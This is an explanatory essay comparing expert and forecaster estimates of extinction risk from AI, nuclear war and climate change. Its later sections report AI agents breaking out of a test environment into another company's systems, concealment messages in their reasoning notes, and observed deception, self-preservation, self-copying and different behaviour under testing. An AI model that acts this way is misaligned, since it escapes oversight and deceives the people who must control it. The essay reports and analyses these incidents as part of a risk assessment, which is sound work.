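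The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament sought estimates from many people who had a reason to be careful, rather than relying on one person's guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialized in AI or nuclear weapons. The institute describes the AI results in a post on the EA Forum.

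Participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. They had to write down their reasons, and FRI gave prizes for good ones. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked yet, so FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and more accurate predictions earned better scores. The hope is that predicting other people's careful judgements will make participants think carefully themselves.

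The participants argued about AI much as the technology leaders do. Those who doubted that AI could kill everyone said that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that a system might only need to succeed once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

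The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's estimates. The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below. The tournament figures are all in the EA Forum post except the experts' two for nuclear war, which are in FRI's full report.

| Estimate | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
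| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | none |
| Experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | none |
| Superforecasters: 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | none |
| Experts: 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | none |

The superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But they considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Their order reverses because they expected very different things to follow once a disaster had begun. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough idea of how often they thought a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone: about one time in six for AI, and about one time in 54 for nuclear war. (This is only approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

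If there are eight billion people and every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of them, the superforecasters' figures imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. But 10% is the minimum death toll for a catastrophe. If the typical toll for both threats is above about 14%, nuclear war causes more expected deaths than AI, and some estimates for a large nuclear war are far higher than that. Someone who counts only expected deaths could therefore use these forecasts to rank nuclear war first, whereas Ord would still rank AI first.

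The experts put AI first for both mass death and extinction, though by a much smaller margin for mass death. But the AI forecasts came from specialists in AI and the nuclear forecasts from specialists in nuclear weapons, so the gap may reflect differences between the forecasters as well as between the threats. If specialists generally exaggerate the danger they study, AI may rank first because AI specialists exaggerate more.

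Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. FRI's post is therefore wrong, for these two threats, to claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, though not on their size. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament agreed much more on how the risks of extinction compare than on how large they are. The experts' estimates for both threats are around eight times as high as the superforecasters', but their figure for AI is still between five and six times their figure for nuclear war.

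The tournament can't show whether AI is more dangerous than climate change, because FRI's list of possible causes of catastrophe has no entry for climate change. Its climate questions were about things such as how much temperatures would rise and what green hydrogen would cost. The superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 9.05%, while their estimates for the named causes add up to about 8%. The difference can't be treated as the risk from climate change, because FRI asked about the total separately and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total.

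FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups assigned more to AI than to any other risk, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. When FRI asked the superforecasters after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have thought that extra money should go to AI because it was neglected.

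### How the forecasts have held up

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the four tests. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

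Many participants thought faster progress would bring greater danger, though it need not. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked some of them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters' original figures are probably lower than they would give now. Disagreement about how soon AI would arrive was not the main reason the groups differed, since the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups made the same assumption about timing.

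FRI found almost no difference between the two groups' overall accuracy on the 38 questions, so their record so far gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Participants with better scores did not give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which the institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. The estimate was 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

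For the rapid future, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. FRI also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid future and roughly 30% in the slow one. The typical expert therefore ranks AI above all other causes combined, including nuclear war and climate change, if AI improves quickly, but below them combined if it improves slowly.

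The estimates depend partly on how experts attributed catastrophes to different causes. Those who assigned AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others on the panel treated the older dangers as separate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the general question, which set no deadline, was 5%.

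AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean was higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2023 survey, individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

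These answers cover more than extinction. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but people often leave out disempowerment when they cite the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* in November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, described the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A researcher who thought humans were more likely to survive as powerless dependants of machines than to die out could have answered 10% while giving extinction a much lower chance.

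The phrase is also vague. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) mocks a similar phrase used by the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks what could be as bad as extinction. Ord's unrecoverable dystopia is one answer, but not all respondents had his book in mind, and nobody knows how they divided their probability between extinction and similarly bad outcomes.

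About one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, so the result may depend on who chose to. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, a finding that 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk would mean that only about 20% of all researchers did. The same correction would reduce the new edition's 51% to about 26%. Portfolio reports a possible bias in a different direction, because the survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

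A public event on AI risk at Harvard provides a much more extreme case of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience's median answer to a nearly identical question was about 50% before the speakers began. Most people who attend such an event are already worried about AI. Selection does not explain all of the tenfold difference from the survey of researchers, however, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and more than two years had passed since that survey.

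The wording of a question also affects researchers' estimates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. In the latest survey the median answers were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years between nearly equivalent questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an even larger gap in the 2023 survey. If researchers' answers about when AI will reach a milestone are this inconsistent, their answers about what happens afterwards are unlikely to be more reliable.

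Smaller polls from the autumn of 2026 show the same spread. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in early October saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. But the most common answer for the main danger of the next ten years was misuse, at about 38%. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group refused to estimate it for lack of knowledge.

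None of these surveys includes a comparable estimate for nuclear war or climate change. A researcher who answers 10% for AI thinks the risk is serious, but may not know whether it is larger than the risk from nuclear weapons.

### Personal estimates

Musk said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and that he probably agreed with Hinton about this. He gave no time frame and no figure for nuclear war, so his estimate can't support his 2018 claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. His estimate also isn't independent of Hinton's view.

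Evan Hubinger gave a more specific estimate in September 2026, when he wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends around 2030 rather than in 2036. Coxon did refer to the end of the decade, and the two men's warnings are easy to confuse.

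*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from other insiders, with differing conditions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that an absurdly high number, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He and Irving spoke in an interview series whose makers acknowledge that they chose people through their own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented.

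Several estimates put the risk at 10%, which can make the figure look like a consensus. Ord gave it in 2020, and it is now the researchers' median. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). Chatbots also give this figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put the survey question to 241 AI models, and warns that the answers probably echo polls in the training data.

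These people disagree. Ord and Hubinger both give a figure of 10%, but Ord's covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. If a 10% risk of extinction per decade continued for a century, the total risk would be about 65%. On that assumption, Hubinger is at least six times as pessimistic as Ord.

### The case against using such numbers

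Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all these figures are guesses and that governments should not act on them. They say there are three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none of them works for AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash because many similar drivers have crashed. No similar cases exist for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the industrial revolution or animal extinctions instead, but neither is evidence of whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

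A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a tested theory. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size increases, so they can estimate how often impacts large enough to threaten humanity occur. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

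The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, and its credibility depends on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting existential risk from AI. They also show that ordinary scoring can hardly detect when a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very unlikely events. For example, a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never goes below 1% would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, overstating it ten-thousandfold. Her scores would still be almost as good as those of a forecaster who always reports the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule, to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart.

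Those enormous numbers partly reflect their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still far more than any real tournament includes, so their conclusion holds.

They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which makes it safer to guess high. Consistent with this, the fifth of AI experts in the tournament who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared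 with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But that group had only five people, and FRI warns that judging forecasters by how well they predict others' answers, known as reciprocal scoring, may reward familiarity with other forecasters more than accuracy about the world.

Their criticism is strongest against anyone who cites 10% as if it were a measurement. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, from Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, makes the same complaint. It calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but also calls it unwise to dismiss people's fears altogether. The criticism applies in part to nuclear war and climate change too. Records of nuclear crises and false alarms help in estimating the chance of war, and physical theory helps in predicting temperatures. But nobody has seen a nuclear war or a changing climate destroy a civilisation of billions, so Ord's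 estimates of 1 in 1,000 for each also depend heavily on judgement.

Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, defends the numbers as a way to find out what people disagree about. He says in an interview (*#200*) that without a reference set of probabilities, it is much harder to discuss disagreements about policy in such a complicated field. This defence is modest but good, because superforecasters gave nuclear war a higher probability than AI at one threshold and a lower probability at another, a difference that would have been lost if they had only called both risks "dangerous".

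Other defenders of forecasting reply that if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify Huang's 0% either. Governments must still decide how much to spend on each threat, and those decisions depend on some view of the risks, even if it is never written down. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose measures that help across a wide range of possible risks. That is good advice for cheap measures such as screening DNA orders, but it is less useful for expensive ones, such as slowing AI development for years, because whether those are worthwhile depends on how large the risk is.

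### What would settle the dispute

No one would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so the best available test is to see who is right about the events that would come first. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI will also be able to check whether people who predicted well over eight years hold different views about the long-term risks. A clear link between accuracy and those views would be a reason to trust one side more, though Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that forecasting extinction is a different skill.

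Comparing the three threats properly would take a better survey, in which the same people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and climate change over the same period, with separate answers for mass death, extinction and permanent disempowerment. The survey would also need a rule for disasters with more than one cause, such as a nuclear war that an AI system helped to start. The results would show how informed people rank the threats, and whether the ranking depends on which outcome they are forecasting.

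Whether that ranking was correct would still depend on the second of Ord's guesses, how likely people are to lose control of an AI system more capable than themselves. Researchers can get some evidence about this without building such a system. The estimate should go up if increasingly capable systems keep breaking out of tests that, unlike the one in July 2026, have all their safeguards in place. It should come down if the systems stay within their instructions for years while doing important work.

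## Whether each threat could cause human extinction

The superforecasters' answers imply about a one-in-six chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, compared with one in 54 for a nuclear catastrophe. Whether so large a gap is reasonable depends on how each threat would kill people. Scientists have observed some of the steps by which nuclear war or climate change could do so, and have used computer models to study many of the others. Most of the steps proposed for AI are supported only by argument.

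A threat can be terrible and well documented without being a threat of extinction. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, while the tournament's threshold for extinction was a population below 5,000.

### From burning cities to famine

If the theory of nuclear winter is right, soot from cities burning in a large nuclear war would cool the climate and cause harvests to fail. The resulting hunger would kill many more people than the explosions, including in countries that were not attacked.

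At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence for each of these steps in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate what any particular war would do. It found that knowledge is weakest about how cities would burn and how people would react to the shock, and warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next.

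Cities burn after nuclear attacks, as Hiroshima did in 1945, but the committee cautioned that past urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials, city layouts and fire standards have changed. A blast wave can put out flames as well as start them, and scientists understand little about how the rubble of a modern city would burn.

The effect of the smoke depends heavily on its height, because rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. After huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020, scientists watched sunlight heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere, where it travelled around the world for many months. Smoke can therefore rise this way, but it has never done so on anything like the scale of a nuclear war. Those fires produced at most about 20,000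 tonnes of soot, whereas the smallest war in the best-known famine study would produce five million tonnes, 250 times as much.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers largely agree that the whole planet would cool substantially if a lot of soot rose high into the atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when the astrophysicist Carl Sagan warned that even a successful first strike could endanger the country that launched it. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that there were too many unknowns to tell. Later studies that decade moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that the cooling would be catastrophic.

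Scientists at universities and civilian agencies still tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories have a stake in the answer, since a first strike makes little sense if the attacker then starves. That motive may help explain the disagreement, but it isn't evidence of how much soot would rise. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

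The figure of more than five billion deaths comes from a 2022 study by climate, crop and fishery modellers, including Alan Robock, who later signed the CAIS statement. They simulated how six amounts of soot would affect sunlight, temperature and rain, and then how those changes would affect harvests and fish catches. For each country, they worked out how many people the remaining food could keep alive if those people got just enough to survive and everyone else got nothing. The table gives four of their scenarios.

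| War | Warheads used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

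In the worst of the simulated nuclear wars, the calories the world gets from its main crops fall by about 90% within three or four years. Even in the smallest, they fall by 7%, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

These death tolls depend on human choices as well as on soot. The largest war between India and Pakistan would starve 2.5 billion people if, as the modellers assumed, countries stopped trading food and people ate half of the grain that now feeds livestock. There would be enough food for everybody if people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. Neither result is realistic, because the first would require perfect rationing within each country and the second would require perfect generosity between countries.

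The worst case also involves a bigger war than any of the four that the National Academies committee proposed as starting points for future models. The largest of those has 2,000 warheads, although the committee said the real number could be considerably lower or higher. It also thought countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. But famine wouldn't necessarily decrease in proportion to the number of warheads. In the table, 500 warheads on densely populated cities in India and Pakistan produce almost a third as much soot as 4,400 warheads elsewhere.

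Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Some of those deaths would come up to a century later, because exposure raises a person's risk for life. They would add to the harm from the war but wouldn't make human extinction more likely.

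### Why billions of deaths may not be extinction

The worst war in the famine study would kill about 5.7 billion people through explosions and hunger, and leave about a billion alive. These figures are based on the 2010 population of the countries covered, which was 6.7 billion. Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most countries, partly because Australian wheat would grow nearly as well as before, or better, but they might have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

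Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives physical reasons to expect that some people would survive a nuclear war in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone, because people are so numerous and spread out, or to contaminate all the usable farmland with radiation. Even if every warhead were aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

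The fate of those billion people is much less clear. The famine study counts the starving only to the end of the second year, and it doesn't model whether governments, transport or medicine would still function. RAND's researchers warned that a much smaller human population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The evidence for Tallinn's belief that nuclear war would leave survivors is therefore stronger than the evidence for his belief that they would rebuild.

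### How much warming, and how much harm

Experts compared climate change with nuclear war long before technology leaders compared AI with either. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that a 1988 conference in Toronto ranked the worst possible effects of climate change just below a worldwide nuclear war.

Scientists measure past warming directly and use models to project future warming. In 2022, according to Kemp and colleagues, the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, or about 2.4°C if governments kept all their promises for 2030. Few people think warming of that size would kill everyone. The case for extinction depends on the chance of much more warming than expected. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 3°C, but values far above that are more likely than values far below it, and the IPCC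 allows an 18% chance of more than 4.5°C.

Feedbacks could push temperatures higher still. In the most alarming example in *Climate Endgame*, simulations show large banks of low cloud suddenly breaking up, which warms the planet by about another 8°C. By the end of the century, the world could approach the carbon dioxide concentration that triggers this. Kemp and colleagues describe such effects as largely speculative and mention that other feedbacks might dampen the warming.

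Modellers estimate that at 2°C of warming, there is a 7% chance in any given year that the four regions growing most of the world's maize will lose more than a tenth of their crop. At 4°C, they put the chance at 86%. About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in such places by 2070.

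Getting from there to extinction takes several more steps, and nobody has modelled them together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that hunger, displacement and economic damage could reinforce one another until states fail or go to war, much as separate failures combined to cause the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also point out that climate change contributed to the fall of several past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. The geological record is an important warning, especially since carbon is now entering the air faster than at any other known time. But it is a weaker guide to humans than to other species, because people can store food, breed new crops and control indoor temperatures.

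Kemp and colleagues use "endgame territory" to mean the combination of high temperatures and fragile societies at which climate change would become a plausible extinction threat. They don't claim that warming will probably end humanity, and they leave the question of where that territory begins to future research.

The IPCC's reports don't settle the question either. The panel rates five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and harm to threatened ecosystems, but human extinction isn't one of them. It judges the risk to be high or very high in all five between 2 and 3°C of warming. The panel has acknowledged that there are few estimates of the total damage from 3°C or more. Kemp and colleagues attribute this gap partly to climate scientists' fear of sounding alarmist and to the panel's need for consensus. The lack of an extinction forecast in these reports therefore doesn't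 show that the panel has ruled extinction out.

When the National Academies committee presented its findings, it gave nuclear winter researchers the opposite advice, urging them to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of realistic ones, as Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports. Both pieces of advice make sense, because many nuclear studies assumed enormous wars, while many climate studies assumed that governments would meet their targets. Partly because of these choices about what to study, the best-known figures are closer to the worst case for nuclear war than for climate change.

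Vermeer doubts that ordinary warming could kill everyone, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. That seems reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how many people those places could support. Warming could also contribute to extinction indirectly. The argument that nuclear war would leave enough survivors to rebuild depends on a reasonably stable climate, and Kemp and colleagues warn that the survivors might not have one.

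### RAND's attempt to describe extinction by AI

Scientists cannot model an AI takeover the way they model soot from a nuclear war, because there are no known equations for what a superintelligence would do. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* takes a simpler approach. It examines whether an AI system could kill everyone using dangers that people already understand fairly well.

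The team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, or a disaster that left a few thousand survivors, since even that many might revive the species. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, which let them avoid the argument about machine motives that divides LeCun and Hinton.

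Nuclear weapons failed the test. Even if an AI system somehow launched every warhead, people would survive for the reasons that Vermeer gives above.

The researchers found an engineered pandemic harder to dismiss. They thought a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects is probably possible. But isolated communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, so an AI system would have to find and kill them some other way. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died. The researchers could not decide whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and The Sociable quotes their conclusion that they "cannot rule out the possibility."

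The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A quantity weighing less than a year's plastic production could leave the Earth too hot for humans. RAND's team called this "a true extinction threat" that could disprove its hypothesis, but acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would help. A determined government might be able to do the same without AI, so this scenario is better evidence that extinction is physically possible than that AI would cause it.

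Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction in any of the scenarios: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to survive without human maintenance. He thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened extinction.

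RAND's list of requirements is less reassuring than it looks. The machine that Altman described in 2015, which gets rid of people because they are in its way, would satisfy the first requirement even if extinction were only a step towards its ultimate goal. Bostrom's calculating device wouldn't have to aim at extinction at all, since it kills people by using up the matter they live on. RAND's team didn't examine anything like that, presumably because no existing technology can do it.

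### Whether control would come before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had tested the wrong thing, because an AI system would not have to kill everyone at once. It could first take control by killing or frightening relatively few people, and later cause extinction by any method.

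The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. From this the group calculates that taking control of the country required killing about 0.01% of its population. It adds that an AI system could also win people over with propaganda, or hire them with money stolen from banks. RAND had thought that a pandemic scenario would need capable robots, but the group replies that ordinary workers might be enough.

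This is a good objection to RAND's method. RAND's reassurance depends on remote villages and islands, but these would offer little protection if people had permanently lost control, because there would be no hurry to reach them. The objection also applies to the gradual loss of control that Tallinn fears, which might not involve violence at first.

The example from Rotterdam is less convincing. The bombing came at the end of a military campaign that the Dutch were already losing, so the 0.01% leaves out much of what made them surrender. They also expected to survive the occupation, and people who expected to die would have had far more reason to keep fighting. The occupation ended after five years because Germany didn't control all the armies outside the Netherlands. An AI system would have to take over everywhere, or at least prevent anyone from coming to the rescue.

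An AI system could take permanent control of humanity without causing extinction. That would still be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but the system would need some reason to kill the people it ruled. The Existential Risk Observatory says extinction could follow "if desired", without specifying what that reason would be. It also concedes that the whole scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

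### What the incidents of 2026 add

AI might kill everyone by two main routes, and the evidence for them is uneven. The table outlines the steps.

| Route | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone wants to kill as many people as possible | Observed |
| Misuse | AI gives that person useful help | Observed for cyberattacks, disputed for biological weapons |
| Misuse | The attack kills a large share of humanity | Argued |
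| Misuse | The survivors die too | Argued |
| Loss of control | AI agents act against their developers' wishes | Observed |
| Loss of control | They break into other organisations' systems | Observed in July 2026, after testers had removed safeguards |
| Loss of control | They become impossible to stop | Argued, with some warning signs in tests |
| Loss of control | They gain enough power to threaten everyone | Argued |
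| Loss of control | Everyone dies | Argued |

One row of this table was supported only by argument until the attack on Hugging Face. Someone could reasonably have doubted that AI agents would leave a test environment and break into another company, but they have now done so. It remains open to doubt whether they could do it with their safeguards in place, and whether they could stay out of reach afterwards.

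However, the attack falls far short of RAND's four requirements. Nothing about it suggests that the agents aimed to kill anyone. They got into computer systems, but there is no sign that they gained control of factories, laboratories or weapons. They ran on machines that people powered and could switch off. The attack comes closest to meeting the concealment requirement, because of the messages that AI apparently left in its own reasoning notes. Even that is some way from deceiving the many people whose help an extinction plot would need.

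*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) reports that experts generally don't think today's chatbots are plotting to end the world. To cause a loss of control, AI systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. But the article notes that recent agents have acted on their own, and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

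It is hard to say how close current systems are to that point. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says researchers have found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. But it finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on which warning signs matter most, so a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that disaster is nearer. It adds that models may behave differently when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

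The incidents are much better evidence of smaller harms than of extinction. Another RAND paper predicts that misbehaviour by AI agents, from minor mistakes to physical damage, will become a normal risk for businesses and governments. After the July attack, Amodei also warned of economic damage rather than mass death.

Evidence about misuse is similarly limited. Developers' tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons bear on the second row of the table, where Gates believes AI has already crossed a threshold. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker could then make and spread a disease, and even less about whether the disease would reach everyone. A model could make attacks far more likely, and justify strict controls on its release, without making extinction plausible. Someone with better technical help than Aum Shinrikyo had might kill thousands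 or even millions of people, but humanity would survive.

### Better evidence for a smaller harm

The evidence for catastrophe is much better for nuclear war and climate change than for AI. Warheads exist, soot blocks sunlight, carbon dioxide warms the planet and crops fail when the weather changes too much. Researchers can debate each quantity and test how changing it in a model affects the result. The same evidence also suggests limits to the damage. Nuclear war could kill billions but would probably leave survivors. Warming could do enormous damage, but nobody has shown how it would make every part of the Earth uninhabitable, and the most extreme feedbacks are speculative.

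The evidence is weaker for AI, but the possible harm has no obvious limit. Nobody can say how many people a superintelligence could kill, because nobody knows what it would be able to do. Models of famine after a nuclear war use tonnes of soot as an input, but AI has no equivalent quantity to measure. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a book chapter on the risks of artificially cooling the planet, says researchers have no agreed framework for judging how much different dangers contribute to global catastrophic risk. It describes general-purpose AI as a more speculative risk among those usually listed.

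People who rank AI first care most about the lack of a limit on the harm it could do. They argue that if humanity would probably survive nuclear war and climate change, but might not survive AI, then even a modest chance of extinction from AI outweighs a much better established chance of a disaster that people would survive. They also say that waiting for better evidence is dangerous, because the first clear proof that people can't control a superintelligence might be the disaster itself. That may be true, but proof would also be lacking if there were no such danger.

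People who rank AI below nuclear war and climate change care most about the lack of evidence. AI would cause extinction only if every step in a chain of events happened, and the later steps have never happened, even on a small scale. They argue that if unlimited harm could make up for weak evidence, anyone could put a new danger at the top of the list by imagining that it would kill everyone. They would rather governments dealt with nuclear weapons that are ready to launch and a climate that is already changing.

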